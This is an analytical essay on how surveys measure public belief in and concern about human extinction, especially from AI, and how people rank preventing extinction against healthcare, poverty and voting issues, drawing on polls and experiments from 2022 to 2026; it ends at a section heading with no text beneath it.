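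People can be just as casual about high estimates. Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, was asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction. Khan said she had to be an optimist and then put it at about 15 percent, although for most purposes a 15 percent chance of everyone dying would be an emergency.

Most people probably believe roughly that extinction this century is unlikely but possible, and make up a number when asked for one. Greenberg's surveys are consistent with this, since samples of more than 200 people gave median answers of 1 percent and 1 in 10 million to the same question. The 5 percent figure is therefore a poor basis for calculating how much the public would want to spend on prevention. It is more useful for comparing groups who answered the same question in the same format, because any bias in the numbers should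 affect both groups similarly.

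## Which threats people fear most, and how concern about AI has grown

Americans pick nuclear war more often than any other likely cause of human extinction. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 US adult citizens in August 2025 to choose from a list up to three causes they thought most likely. Of the respondents, 55 percent chose nuclear war, 34 percent climate change, 26 percent a pandemic, 22 percent an asteroid, and 16 percent robots or AI, which specialists would rank well above asteroids. A volcanic eruption or tsunami (15 percent), a religious apocalypse (12 percent) and the bees dying out (11 percent) came just behind AI.

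Democrats and Republicans chose nuclear war about equally often (56 and 55 percent), but 56 percent of Democrats chose climate change, compared with 12 percent of Republicans. About as many Republicans chose the bees as chose climate change. Republicans were also more likely than Democrats to choose AI, by 18 percent to 12, but the gap may be a poor measure of how dangerous they think AI is. Respondents could choose at most three causes, and Democrats had used more of their choices on climate change and pandemics. Rethink Priorities suggests the same explanation for a result in Britain, where voters for the right-wing party Reform UK tended to be the most likely to name AI. They were much less likely than other voters to name climate change, which left room for a less obvious answer.

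### Lists, open questions and ratings

AI's rank among the threats depends on how pollsters ask the question. The first three columns of the table give the percentage of people who named each threat as one of the most likely causes of extinction. The last column gives the percentage who were at least somewhat concerned about each one when YouGov asked 1,000 Americans about nine threats separately.

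| Threat | US, list, 2025 | Britain, list, 2023 | Britain, open question, 2024 | US, concern, April 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war or weapons | 55 | 55 | 42 | 66 |
| Climate change | 34 | 38 | 58 | 52 |
| Pandemic | 26 | 29 | 37 | 53 |
| Asteroid or other cosmic event | 22 | 20 | 25 | 37 |
| AI | 16 | 17 | 9 | 46 |

The two British surveys are the best test of how giving people a list of threats affects their answers. In 2023 YouGov gave Britons a list, and they ranked the threats in the same order as Americans did two years later. In the summer of 2024 Rethink Priorities instead asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to write down three things that could end humanity in the next 100 years, and weighted the answers to match the population. Climate change ranked above nuclear war in these answers, whereas it had ranked below it in the YouGov survey.

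That reversal comes mostly from how the researchers sorted the answers. Many people wrote "war" without mentioning nuclear weapons, and Rethink Priorities put those answers in a separate category. When it combined all mentions of war and weapons of mass destruction, the total was 75 percent, compared with 65 percent for climate change, pollution and other environmental problems combined, so war comes first in both formats.

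The fall in AI's share, from 17 to 9 percent, is harder to dismiss. Most people who saw the list seem to have chosen about two threats, while nine in ten of those who answered the open question named three. With more answers per person, most threats should have gained, as climate change and pandemics did. If people had added a third answer in the same proportions as the first two, AI would have risen to about 25 percent. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of AI until they see it on a list, or may think of it but worry that writing it down would look silly.

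Other surveys with open-ended questions have produced similar figures. Rethink Priorities cites results from the Existential Risk Observatory in which about 7 percent of Americans and 11 percent of Dutch people named AI, and the Observatory's American survey of April 2023 found 12 percent. So roughly one person in ten names AI unprompted, at least in the three countries where researchers have asked. These surveys are all from 2024 or earlier, and the American list is from August 2025. AI may have moved up since then, because people heard much more about its dangers in 2026.

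Concern about AI is much higher when people rate each threat separately and can choose one without giving up another. In April 2023, AI ranked close behind climate change and pandemics and ahead of asteroids, though nuclear weapons and a world war each concerned 66 percent of people.

### Concern about AI since 2023

Few polls can show whether concern about AI has grown. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that long-run, comparable data on attitudes to AI are rare, because most pollsters ask a question only once. YouGov, however, has repeatedly asked Americans since April 2023 how concerned they are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". The wording has stayed the same, except that the 2026 version spells out "artificial intelligence".

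| Fieldwork | Sample | Very concerned (%) | Somewhat concerned (%) | Total (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 19 | 27 | 46 |
| November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 18 | 25 | 43 |
| November–December 2024 | 1,110 adults | – | – | 36 |
| March–April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | 18 | 27 | 45 |

The 2024 figure comes from a report by the trade publication MarketingProfs, and the last row from YouGov's *AI* (2026). Concern fell by 10 points between April 2023 and late 2024, then rose by 9. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain either change. But the total in spring 2026 was no higher than it had been three years earlier, four months after ChatGPT's release, so the series shows a steep rise only if it starts in 2024 rather than 2023.

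YouGov found the same total, 46 percent, when it ran a second poll a few days later to check whether the wording before the question had inflated the first figure. In the first poll, people had just read about a proposed pause in AI development and the "profound risks to society and humanity" that its supporters feared. In the second, YouGov moved the pause question to the end, asked about eight other threats as well, and put the question about concern only to people who thought it possible for AI to end humanity.

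The total share of people who were concerned stayed about the same between YouGov's polls of November 2023 and spring 2026. Over that period, the share who were "not at all concerned" fell from 23 to 16 percent, while the share who were not sure rose from 11 to 18 percent.

Age differences have also disappeared. In April 2023, 60 percent of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30 percent of those aged 65 and over. Three years later the figures were 43 and 44 percent, so young people seem to have become less worried and older people more worried. Each group contains only a few hundred people, with margins of error of roughly 7 to 9 points in 2026, so the exact size of the change is uncertain. But sampling error alone is very unlikely to explain the gap's fall from 30 points to 1.

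Liberals and conservatives have diverged in their concern about AI. According to YouGov, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned in 2023. By September 2026, the figures were 61 and 44 percent. If liberals are about a quarter of the population and nobody else changed their mind, the rise among liberals would increase the national total by only about 5 points.

Much of the divide may be very recent. In the spring 2026 poll, 52 percent of Democrats and 48 percent of Republicans were concerned, a difference well within the margin of error, although liberals and conservatives may differ by more than Democrats and Republicans do. But the parties differed widely on a broader question in September 2026. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 percent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared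 with 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans. Many respondents were presumably thinking of risks well short of extinction.

President Trump has dismissed warnings about existential risk, which may lead some liberals to take them more seriously. But he does not seem to have reassured conservatives, who are as concerned as they were in 2023.

Americans' attitudes to AI in general barely changed between June 2025 and June 2026, according to Pew Research Center (2026). In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, published after a week of warnings about AI, describes growing worry about AI's general impact rather than extinction.

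### The polls of September 2026

In September 2026 three American polls found majorities worried about AI harming or destroying humanity. By then several industry leaders, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, had called for slower development of advanced AI, and rogue AI agents were in the news.

The first was a poll for *Politico*, in which the London firm Public First questioned 2,064 US adults online on September 13–15 about the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 percent called this "almost certain", 20 percent called the risk "significant" and 26 percent called it moderate. Together they make up 63 percent, which the newspaper rounds to two-thirds. Seventy percent of 2024 Kamala Harris voters and 60 percent of Trump voters saw at least a moderate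 risk.

These answers are more directly about likelihood than YouGov's, but they are hard to turn into probabilities. A "moderate" risk of everyone dying could mean 1 percent to one person and 40 percent to another. The newspaper says the question was about AI "eventually" destroying humanity, and people give much higher estimates of extinction when there is no deadline. Still, even among the specialists who worry most about AI, only a few would go as far as the 17 percent who answered "almost certain."

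CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 18, 2026) found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. Such harm could be as limited as a single fatal accident, far short of human extinction, so the result is evidence that people fear uncontrolled AI but provides little evidence about whether they fear extinction.

The highest figure comes from a national survey of adults that the Quinnipiac University Poll released on September 30. In it, 38 percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Another 14 percent were not so concerned, and 11 percent were not concerned at all.

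YouGov's 45 percent in the spring and Quinnipiac's later 73 percent do not show that concern rose by 28 points, because the polls asked different questions. YouGov asked about AI that "will cause the end of the human race", whereas Quinnipiac asked about AI that "could potentially threaten" survival. Someone can easily accept the second possibility and reject the first. YouGov also offered "not sure" as an answer, which 18 percent chose. Among its respondents who gave an opinion, 54 percent were concerned, so the treatment of undecided people could account for about 9 of the 28 points. Wording, the way the pollsters reached people and five months of alarming news could all have contributed to the rest, and nobody can separate their effects without asking the same question twice.

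When Quinnipiac asked a broader question in March, 80 percent were concerned about AI in general, including 38 percent who were very concerned (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). In September, 38 percent were also very concerned about human survival. Some people may have a settled level of worry about AI and report it whichever danger the pollster mentions.

The September polls also differed on what people want done. Given two options, 48 percent in the *Politico* poll said AI was "good enough" and companies should pause development, while 31 percent wanted them to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 percent wanted them to slow down. Many people seem to prefer slowing down to stopping when both are options.

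### What "concerned" means

Any question that begins "How concerned are you" can be read in two ways. Respondents may report how worried they are after allowing for how unlikely the event is, or how terrible it would be if it happened. Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million could reasonably answer "not at all concerned" on the first reading and "very concerned" on the second. Pollsters cannot tell from the answer which reading the respondent had in mind.

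In its second poll of April 2023, YouGov asked people how likely various threats were to wipe out humanity and how concerned they were about each. The answers differed widely for an act of God, which ranked third for likelihood. 62 percent called it at least somewhat likely, but only 42 percent were concerned about it. Believers may welcome such an ending, or see no point in worrying about something they can't prevent. For AI the two figures were close, with 44 percent calling it at least somewhat likely and 46 percent concerned. These are not necessarily the same people, since some may think AI extinction is likely without being concerned, or worry about it despite thinking it unlikely.

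Naming a cause can also raise concern by giving people something vivid to picture. Before the same YouGov poll mentioned any threats, 43 percent of respondents said they were concerned about the end of the human race. Later, 66 percent said they were concerned about nuclear weapons causing it. The first figure should have been at least as high as the second, because anyone worried about extinction by nuclear weapons is worried about extinction. YouGov attributes the difference to the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event more likely than a general one that includes it.

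The same effect may raise concern about AI, although the evidence is weaker. In a February 2026 YouGov poll of 2,177 adult citizens, 41 percent were concerned about the possibility that "a technology" would end the human race. About a month later, 45 percent were concerned about AI doing so, even though AI is a technology. The difference is within the margin of error.

A headline such as "73 percent fear that AI threatens human survival" is good evidence that most Americans don't regard the idea as absurd. It is poor evidence of how many expect extinction, and worse evidence of how many would give up something to prevent it. Jain reported, for example, that in early summer 2026 more than four times as many voters thought AI was likely to cause extinction as ranked AI among their top two issues.

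The share who answer "very concerned" is probably a better guide to serious worry than the usual total, which includes people who may answer "somewhat concerned" merely because it seems wrong to dismiss the end of the world. In YouGov's series, 19 percent were "very concerned" in April 2023, 18 percent that November and 18 percent in spring 2026. Those figures suggest that the seriously worried remained a stable minority of nearly one in five, at least until that spring.

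### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics argue that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harm that AI already does, such as discrimination by biased systems. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025), using three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read headlines about its immediate effects on society or about its benefits. The researchers compared how worried the groups were about catastrophes and about present harms.

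The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but not less concerned about immediate harms. People in all groups worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe. If the headlines had diverted much concern from immediate harms, experiments of this size should have detected it.

YouGov's spring 2026 poll gives an idea of how much the two kinds of worry differ. The table shows some of the 15 harms it asked about, alongside the question on extinction. Each person rated a random 10 of the 15.

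| Possible result of AI | Very concerned (%) | Somewhat concerned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading video and audio deepfakes | 63 | 18 |
| Less human oversight of decisions | 57 | 23 |
| Erosion of privacy | 54 | 27 |
| Replacement of human jobs | 45 | 31 |
| Creation of harmful weapons | 44 | 28 |
| Reinforcement of social biases | 37 | 28 |
| End of the human race | 18 | 27 |

Of the 15 harms, bias had the fewest people who were very concerned about it, but still twice as many as extinction. The poll shows little sign that three years of public argument about extinction have displaced concern about present harms. However, without earlier figures for the same harms, it can't show whether concern about them would otherwise have been higher.

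Quinnipiac's September poll also supports this, but less clearly than it seems to. In it, 52 percent said they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent said they worried more about autonomous AI agents doing so. The first answer covers present harms such as fraud, but also a terrorist using AI to design a pandemic, which is one of the ways researchers think humanity could end.

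Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are good evidence against the claim that the public has only a fixed amount of worry to divide among AI's dangers. They are weaker evidence about the critics' larger complaint, which is partly about journalists, legislators and funders. A person can rate both bias and extinction as very concerning, but a legislative committee with time for one hearing has to choose between them. Participants also read only a few headlines, so the experiments could miss a slow shift in attention over years of news coverage.

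## Where preventing extinction ranks among other social goals

Most Americans agree that preventing extinction should be society's top priority when asked about it alone, but they put it below healthcare and poverty when they rank it against other goals. In a July 2022 survey by Coleman and colleagues, 62.7 percent of 185 Americans agreed that reducing the risks of extinction should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". In their March 2024 survey, another 251 Americans ranked it sixth of eight goals on average. Both samples came from Prolific, less than two years apart, so the difference probably has more to do with the question than with the people.

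### Extinction on its own

Many of the people who put preventing extinction first might also have agreed that healthcare or education should be the very highest priority, but the researchers did not ask them.

The Center for AI Safety's statement, which calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war, is easier to accept. When Elsey and Moss asked Americans about it in June 2023, an estimated 59 percent agreed, 26 percent disagreed and 12 percent were neutral. There can be dozens of global priorities, and Elsey and Moss warn that people who agree with the statement may not support policies that would give AI the same priority as pandemics or nuclear weapons. In the same survey, 68 percent said they worried about AI "only a little bit" or not at all in daily life.

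For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities asked a new sample to explain their answers, and this time 31 percent disagreed. Of those, 36 percent (about one in nine of the whole sample) said other things mattered more, 23 percent did not believe AI would cause extinction, and 22 percent said AI was not a threat yet. Several objected to the comparison with nuclear war, and many mentioned climate change. Agreeing with the statement does not require putting AI first, but Rethink Priorities points out that "alongside" is ambiguous. Some people may take it to mean that AI is exactly as important as nuclear war, and others only that AI belongs on the same list.

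People readily accept some trade-offs. In September 2026, 86 percent of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed AI development, and 9 percent were opposed. But 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, so slowing it would hardly be a sacrifice for them, unlike giving up money for hospitals.

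### Extinction against seven other goals

In the 2024 ranking, 1 meant most important and 8 least important. The standard deviation measures how much people's rankings of a goal differed.

| Goal | Average rank | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Improving healthcare | 2.63 | 1.55 |
| Reducing poverty | 2.84 | 1.64 |
| Improving education | 3.45 | 1.66 |
| Reducing homelessness | 4.18 | 1.77 |
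| Improving law and order | 5.05 | 2.18 |
| Reducing risks of human extinction in the next 100 years | 5.32 | 2.73 |
| Improving transportation | 5.86 | 1.41 |
| Reducing risks of car crashes | 6.67 | 1.39 |

The gap between law and order and preventing extinction is small enough to be due to chance, so preventing extinction could rank fifth among Americans as a whole. It is very unlikely to rank in the top four.

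People disagreed about where to rank extinction more than if everyone had ranked the goals at random. Random rankings would have given each goal a standard deviation of about 2.3, and extinction's was higher. It was also too high for the rankings to have formed a single cluster. With an average of 5.32, rankings that peaked in one place and tailed off on either side could have a standard deviation of at most about 2.5. The rankings must therefore have clustered in at least two places, most likely near the top and the bottom. For example, 100 rankings would match the published average and standard deviation if 18 people put extinction first, 36 put it last, and the other 46 were spread over the six places in between.

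In that example only 11 people put extinction sixth, so it would be misleading to read the average as mild public interest in preventing extinction. It is more likely that a sizeable minority thinks it matters more than almost anything else on the list, while a larger group thinks it matters less than car crashes.

The result also depends on which goals the researchers chose. All seven alternatives were familiar domestic problems, and the list did not include other catastrophes, foreign aid or national defence. But participants had just answered three questions about extinction, which should have made them think of it more readily than the other goals.

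A larger survey gives a similar order. Rethink Priorities' *Pulse* asked part of a sample of 4,890 US adults in 2024 to rate the importance of ten causes, and weighted the answers to match the population. Cancer research and mental health ranked highest, while existential risk was in the bottom half, along with AI risk and pandemic preparedness. But respondents did not have to choose between causes, and the scores were close together. In a second round in early 2025, reported in Jacomassi's *Which charitable causes do U.S. adults care most about?*, cancer research averaged 8.9 out of 10, and the lowest-rated causes, climate change and farmed animal welfare, averaged 7.4. Existential risk was therefore at most 1.5 points behind cancer research, and its score alone would suggest that the public considered it extremely important.

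Nuclear weapons came fourth in that round, with 8.3. Americans name nuclear war more often than any other likely cause of extinction, so it is odd that they rate nuclear weapons above existential risk in general. They may find a specific danger easier to care about than an abstract one. They may also be thinking of a war that kills millions but leaves most people alive.

### How likely extinction would have to be

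Coleman and colleagues asked people how likely they thought extinction was, and how likely it would have to be for preventing it to come first. Most people's answer to the second question, their required likelihood, was higher than their estimate of the risk. The table includes only people who had not taken part in any of the experiments described below.

| Sample | Median estimate (%) | Median required likelihood (%) | People whose required likelihood was above their estimate (%) |
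|---|---|---|---|
| US, July 2022 | 5 | 30 | 71 |
| China, February 2023 | 15 | 40 | 64 |
| US, January 2023 | – | 20 | 75 |
| US, March 2023 | 12 | 22 | 61 |

The difference between the Chinese figure and the first American one was not statistically significant (p = 0.41).

In the 2022 sample, 62.7 percent of participants agreed that reducing extinction risk should be the very highest priority, but 71.4 percent gave numbers implying that extinction was too unlikely to warrant that priority. These percentages add up to 134, so at least 34 percent of participants, or about 63 people, must have done both, contradicting themselves within one short survey. Either their agreement or their numbers did not reflect a firm view, and perhaps neither did.

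Coleman and colleagues call the required likelihoods "remarkably high", since many experts would put extinction first at far lower odds. But 30 percent isn't absurd, even judged by expected value. Suppose that $100 billion spent on healthcare would save 2 million lives, and that the same sum spent on prevention would remove one-thousandth of the risk of extinction. With 8 billion people alive, prevention would save an expected 8 billion × the chance of extinction × 0.001 lives, which is more than 2 million only if the chance of extinction is above 25 percent.

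| Chance of extinction this century | Expected lives saved by $100 billion of prevention | Lives saved by $100 billion of healthcare |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80,000 | 2 million |
| 5% | 400,000 | 2 million |
| 25% | 2 million | 2 million |
| 30% | 2.4 million | 2 million |

With these invented figures, preventing extinction becomes a better use of money than healthcare when the likelihood of extinction reaches 25 percent. Someone who made these assumptions and counted only people alive today would give a required likelihood close to the American median. If the same money could instead remove one-hundredth of the risk, the required likelihood would fall to 2.5 percent, below the median American's own estimate of 5 percent. So a high required likelihood may reflect doubt about how much prevention money can do, as well as indifference to extinction.

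Few respondents are likely to have done a calculation like this. The question left out what society could do about the risk and what that would cost, so respondents had to make their own assumptions about the most important part of the problem.

### Starting with a city

In January 2023, Coleman and colleagues tried to lower people's required likelihoods to see whether their priorities would change too. They adapted unit asking, a technique from charity research in which people consider a small number of victims before a large one.

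Half of the 1,000 American participants first read about a risk that, if it happened, would certainly kill everyone in a city of one million at some point this century. They gave the lowest probability at which reducing that risk should be society's highest priority. All participants then answered the same question about a risk that would kill the entire world population. Next, they said how they would divide limited resources between reducing extinction risks and each of five other goals: healthcare, education, law and order, transportation and homelessness. The scale ran from −3 (strongly prioritize the other goal) to +3 (strongly prioritize reducing extinction risks). After that, they estimated how likely extinction was.

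The city question cut the median required likelihood from 20 to 9.5 percent, and the share of people whose required likelihood exceeded their own estimate from 75 to 63 percent. But the average on the trade-off scale barely changed, from +0.54 to +0.64 (not statistically significant, p = 0.25).

The drop to 9.5 percent is large, but far smaller than expected value would require. Even if someone would make saving the city the top priority only when its destruction was certain, the threshold would be one million expected deaths. A risk of extinction reaches that threshold at 1 in 8,000, or 0.0125 percent, and the median answer of 9.5 percent is 760 times higher. A person could defend that gap by arguing that extinction is hundreds of times harder to prevent, or could have answered "100 percent" for the city because she thought it should never come first. But it seems more likely that people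 thought the second number should be lower than the first and didn't know by how much.

Coleman and colleagues conclude that people do not mainly set their priorities by comparing how likely extinction is with how likely it would have to be to justify making it a priority. This experiment is weak evidence for that, because the city question moved only about 12 in every 100 people from "not likely enough" to "likely enough" by their own standards. If each of those 12 had become two points more favourable to preventing extinction, a big shift on this scale, the overall average would have risen by only 0.25. The true effect could be that large, since the margin of error runs from slightly below zero to almost 0.3.

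### A lesson in expected value

In March 2023 the researchers tried teaching people to reason about expected value. Participants assigned to the lesson spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to estimate an event's probability and the harm it would do, and to multiply the two. They learned that an unlikely danger can deserve priority if it would do enough harm. They then worked through three practice problems with feedback, and 85 percent got at least two right. The researchers told them to use the method for the rest of the survey.

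The lesson hardly changed the required likelihood (a median of 20 percent, compared with 22 percent without it) or the priority people gave to preventing extinction (an average of −0.69 on the trade-off scale, compared with −0.68), but it lowered their estimates of the chance of extinction. As a result, and contrary to the researchers' hypothesis, the share whose estimate was below the likelihood they required to put preventing extinction first rose from 61 to 77 percent.

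This is better evidence than the city experiment that priorities don't follow from the two likelihoods. If the 16% of people who moved to "not likely enough" had each dropped two points on the trade-off scale, the average would have fallen by about 0.32. The margin of error is roughly a quarter of a point, so a fall that large is unlikely, but a smaller one could have occurred.

Coleman and colleagues suggest that participants may not have known how to apply the lesson to extinction, may already have been reasoning roughly as it taught, or may have priorities that are hard to change. The lesson may also have had two effects that cancelled out. Participants came to think extinction less likely, which should lower its priority, and they practised giving weight to very large stakes, which should raise it. An experiment that gave everyone the same probability of extinction before the lesson could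 separate these effects.

It is also unclear that learning to multiply likelihood by harm should lead people to rank preventing extinction higher. Spending decisions also depend on how much of that harm the money would prevent. A participant could have learned the method and still reasonably thought that the money would do more good if spent on hospitals.

### Opposite answers on the same scale

The two experiments used the same trade-off scale and the same five social goals, but the January participants leaned towards preventing extinction and the March participants leaned against it. A few years earlier, Schubert and colleagues had found a stronger lean towards preventing extinction. They asked 183 Americans how important it was to fund work on extinction risk compared with "other areas of government", such as health care, education and social security. The average answer was 5.43 on a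 scale from 1 to 7, equivalent to +1.43 on a scale from −3 to +3.

| Survey | Compared with | Average, from −3 to +3 |
|---|---|---|
| Schubert and colleagues, first survey | Other areas of government | +1.43 |
| Coleman and colleagues, January 2023, without the city question | Five social goals | +0.54 |
| Coleman and colleagues, March 2023, without the lesson | Five social goals | −0.68 |

The gap of 1.22 points between January and March 2023 is far too large to be due to chance, and is about 12 times the effect of the city question. The two samples were similar in age and came from the same website, and growing publicity about AI in early 2023 should, if anything, have made people more worried in March.

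The most obvious difference is the order of the questions. In March, people estimated the chance of extinction, then said how likely it would have to be for preventing it to come first, and then made the trade-offs. Among those without the lesson, 61 percent had just given an estimate below the likelihood they required. In January, people made the trade-offs right after reading about a risk that would certainly kill everyone if it happened, and before being asked how likely extinction was. Also, only the January question described extinction as "the entire human population being killed".

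If question order is the reason, people's priorities do respond to likelihood when they have just been thinking about it, which would count against the conclusion Coleman and colleagues drew from both experiments. Researchers could test this cheaply by randomly assigning people to the two question orders.

Several features of Schubert and colleagues' question could explain why their result was the most favourable of the three. Respondents compared extinction with "other areas of government" taken together, so they did not have to picture a specific hospital or school losing money. The question did not mention limited resources, and its scale did not mention a time frame. The 2024 ranking, by contrast, limited extinction to the next 100 years, and people think extinction is much more likely when there is no time limit. The paper also reports this result after two others, in which people felt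 strongly that extinction needs to be prevented (6.01 out of 7) and that they have a moral obligation to prevent it (5.69). If participants answered in that order, many would have felt inconsistent rating the funding as unimportant.

A rating scale and a ranking can also give opposite results from the same people. If one person strongly favours preventing extinction over healthcare (+3) and two people slightly favour healthcare (−1 each), the average is +0.33 in favour of preventing extinction, even though two of the three would rank healthcare higher. The wide spread in the 2024 ranking suggests that the public may be divided in roughly this way, with a minority who feel strongly. So the January average of +0.54 and sixth place in the ranking do not necessarily conflict.

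### Why healthcare comes first

An earlier version of *Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2024) described people's priorities as "relatively fixed and hard to change by reason-based interventions". The published version is more cautious, calling fixed priorities one plausible explanation and allowing that people may rely partly on their beliefs about extinction. That caution is justified, because although one unusual question and one short lesson failed to change people's priorities, something about the questionnaire seems to have moved them by more than a point. The evidence better supports describing priorities as hard to change by argument than as fixed.

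People's broader beliefs may matter more than a percentage they give in a survey. The preprint *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive* studied Americans' ideas about how the world will end. According to IFLScience, the researchers asked whether people would support "extreme action" against a risk, such as devoting 10 percent of US GDP to it or imposing martial law. The preprint's full title indicates that beliefs about the apocalypse predict people's responses to global risks. If so, priorities are connected to at least some beliefs about extinction, but that doesn't show that changing the beliefs would change the priorities.

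People may also feel a stronger duty to those who are suffering now, though this cannot be the whole explanation, because extinction this century would also kill many people alive today. It is more plausible when combined with uncertainty, since sick and homeless people already need help, while extinction probably won't happen. In the example above, with a 5 percent chance of extinction, spending $100 billion on prevention lowers the risk by 1 in 20,000. The odds are 19,999 to 1 that the money makes no difference to whether humanity survives, while the same amount spent on healthcare is almost certain to save lives. Many people would choose healthcare for that reason even if the expected number of lives saved were equal.

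People may also doubt that money would help. When Coleman and colleagues asked their March 2023 sample whether society could "meaningfully" reduce the risk of extinction this century, 67 percent agreed to some degree, and the other third were neutral or disagreed. The average answer was 4.9 out of 7. More people accepted a weaker claim: 92 percent of the 2022 sample said humanity could do something to reduce the risk "at least slightly".

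The 2024 sample rated how far different groups could meaningfully reduce the risk if they wanted to. Governments averaged 5.8 out of 7, companies 4.9, social movements 4.0, nonprofits and influential individuals both 3.9, and ordinary citizens 3.0. Because the ratings assume that each group wants to act, someone who believes governments could prevent a nuclear war, but expects them to waste any money set aside for it, would give governments a high score and still prefer to fund hospitals. None of these questions measured how much respondents thought a given sum would achieve.

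Answers about nuclear weapons suggest that such doubts affect what people want to fund. Jacomassi reports that Americans ranked nuclear weapons fourth of ten causes for importance but joint last for donations. Average support for donations was 1.1 on a scale from −3 to +3, compared with 2.4 for cancer research. For the other causes, importance and support for donations were closely correlated. Rethink Priorities suggests that people see little chance of a donation preventing a nuclear war. People might be more supportive of government spending, since they think governments have much more power to reduce the risk.

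Doubt about what money can achieve is the easiest of these explanations to test. Researchers could tell one group that a programme would remove a thousandth of the risk of extinction, tell another group that it would remove a tenth at the same cost, and ask both to rank it against healthcare. If both groups ranked it the same, such doubt would be a poor explanation, and the idea that priorities are fixed would be much more plausible.

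### Is ranking healthcare first a mistake?

Given the figures in the $100 billion example, someone who put the chance of extinction at 5 percent would be right to rank healthcare first, because healthcare saves five times as many lives as prevention. That ranking depends on their estimate of what prevention can achieve.

The ranking also depends on whether future people count. If she gave 80 billion future people, about ten times the present population, the same weight as people alive today, prevention would overtake healthcare at a 2.3 percent chance of extinction instead of 25 percent. Her own estimate of 5 percent would then be high enough to put prevention first. On Bostrom's far larger estimate of the number of future people, healthcare would come first only if prevention achieved almost nothing. The disagreement is then mainly about ethics, and a survey can't settle it.

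Expected value isn't the only reasonable rule. Coleman and colleagues use it as a benchmark but mention others, including a precautionary principle that puts avoiding a catastrophe ahead of any ordinary benefit. Someone who followed that principle would put preventing extinction first even at a low probability, while someone who cared more about being sure to help would favor goals with more certain benefits.

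People are more clearly mistaken when their own answers contradict each other than when they rank healthcare first, which is not inconsistent in itself. At least a third of the 2022 sample said both that preventing extinction should come first and that extinction was too unlikely for its prevention to come first. Someone who rated prevention as more important than healthcare only because of the order of the questions would have no settled view about which matters more.

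A ranking also doesn't show where people would want additional money to go. Healthcare already receives far more money than preventing extinction does, so someone could think healthcare is the more important goal and still want any extra money to go to preventing extinction. The 2022 sample's answers are consistent with this, since the median participant thought 2 percent of world income went to reducing extinction risk and wanted the share to be 11 percent. Asking people how to spend an additional $1 billion would show their budget priorities better than asking which goal matters most.

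## What people do: votes, donations and budget experiments

Voters who think AI is likely to cause human extinction are hardly more likely than other voters to treat AI as an important political issue. *The Argument*, an American online magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026. Jain reported that 27 percent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, 6 percent put AI among their top two issues, and 25 percent thought extinction likely but did not rank AI as important. That leaves about 2 percent, or some 60 people, who did both. Roughly 7 percent of those who thought extinction likely therefore put AI in their top two, compared with 5 or 6 percent of everyone else, though rounding could move either figure by about a point. About two thirds of the people who ranked AI highly did not think it likely to cause extinction, and were presumably concerned about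 jobs or some other problem.

Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. In the same poll, voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. This fits Jain's argument as it applies to jobs. Nobody could vote after experiencing extinction, but a smaller disaster could still make the danger seem real.

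### Top-issue polls around the 2026 midterms

Polls taken closer to the midterm elections of November 3, 2026 put AI lower still. The *New York Times*/Siena and Reuters/Ipsos figures below come from *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), and the NBC News poll comes from *It was a data center election after all* (Reason, 2026). Brent Buchanan of the Republican polling firm Cygnal gave the post-election figure at a webinar described in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). The exit poll, a survey of people who had just voted, appears in *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026).

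| Poll | What voters chose or rated | AI or data centers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| *The Argument*, May–June | Top two issues | 6 |
| *New York Times*/Siena, October | Most important issue in deciding their vote, in their own words | Under 0.5 |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | Most important problem facing the US | 3 |
| NBC News, October | Most important issue facing the country (data centers) | 3 |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove their vote | 1 |
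| NBC News exit poll, November | "Crucial" or "major" factor in their vote | 56 |

The exit poll differs so much from the other polls because its respondents could call any number of things a major factor, while respondents to the others had to choose.

Top-issue questions have the opposite fault, since most answers go to a few big issues. In the *New York Times*/Siena poll, 22 percent named the economy. In the AP Voter Poll, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026), about 4 in 10 voters chose the economy and 3 in 10 the state of democracy. Such questions show little about whether people care about other issues. In battleground states, fewer than 1 percent of voters named AI, but AI still ranked above crime, gun policy and racism.

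None of these polls separated extinction from jobs, electricity bills or other worries about AI, so the share of people who voted mainly on extinction must be smaller than the figures for AI as a whole. This is surprising because a sizeable minority probably put preventing extinction at or near the top of the 2024 ranking of social goals. The difference is partly because the ranking listed extinction, whereas people answering an open question have to think of it themselves. It is also partly because an issue can decide someone's vote only if the candidates differ on it.

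### Did AI decide any votes?

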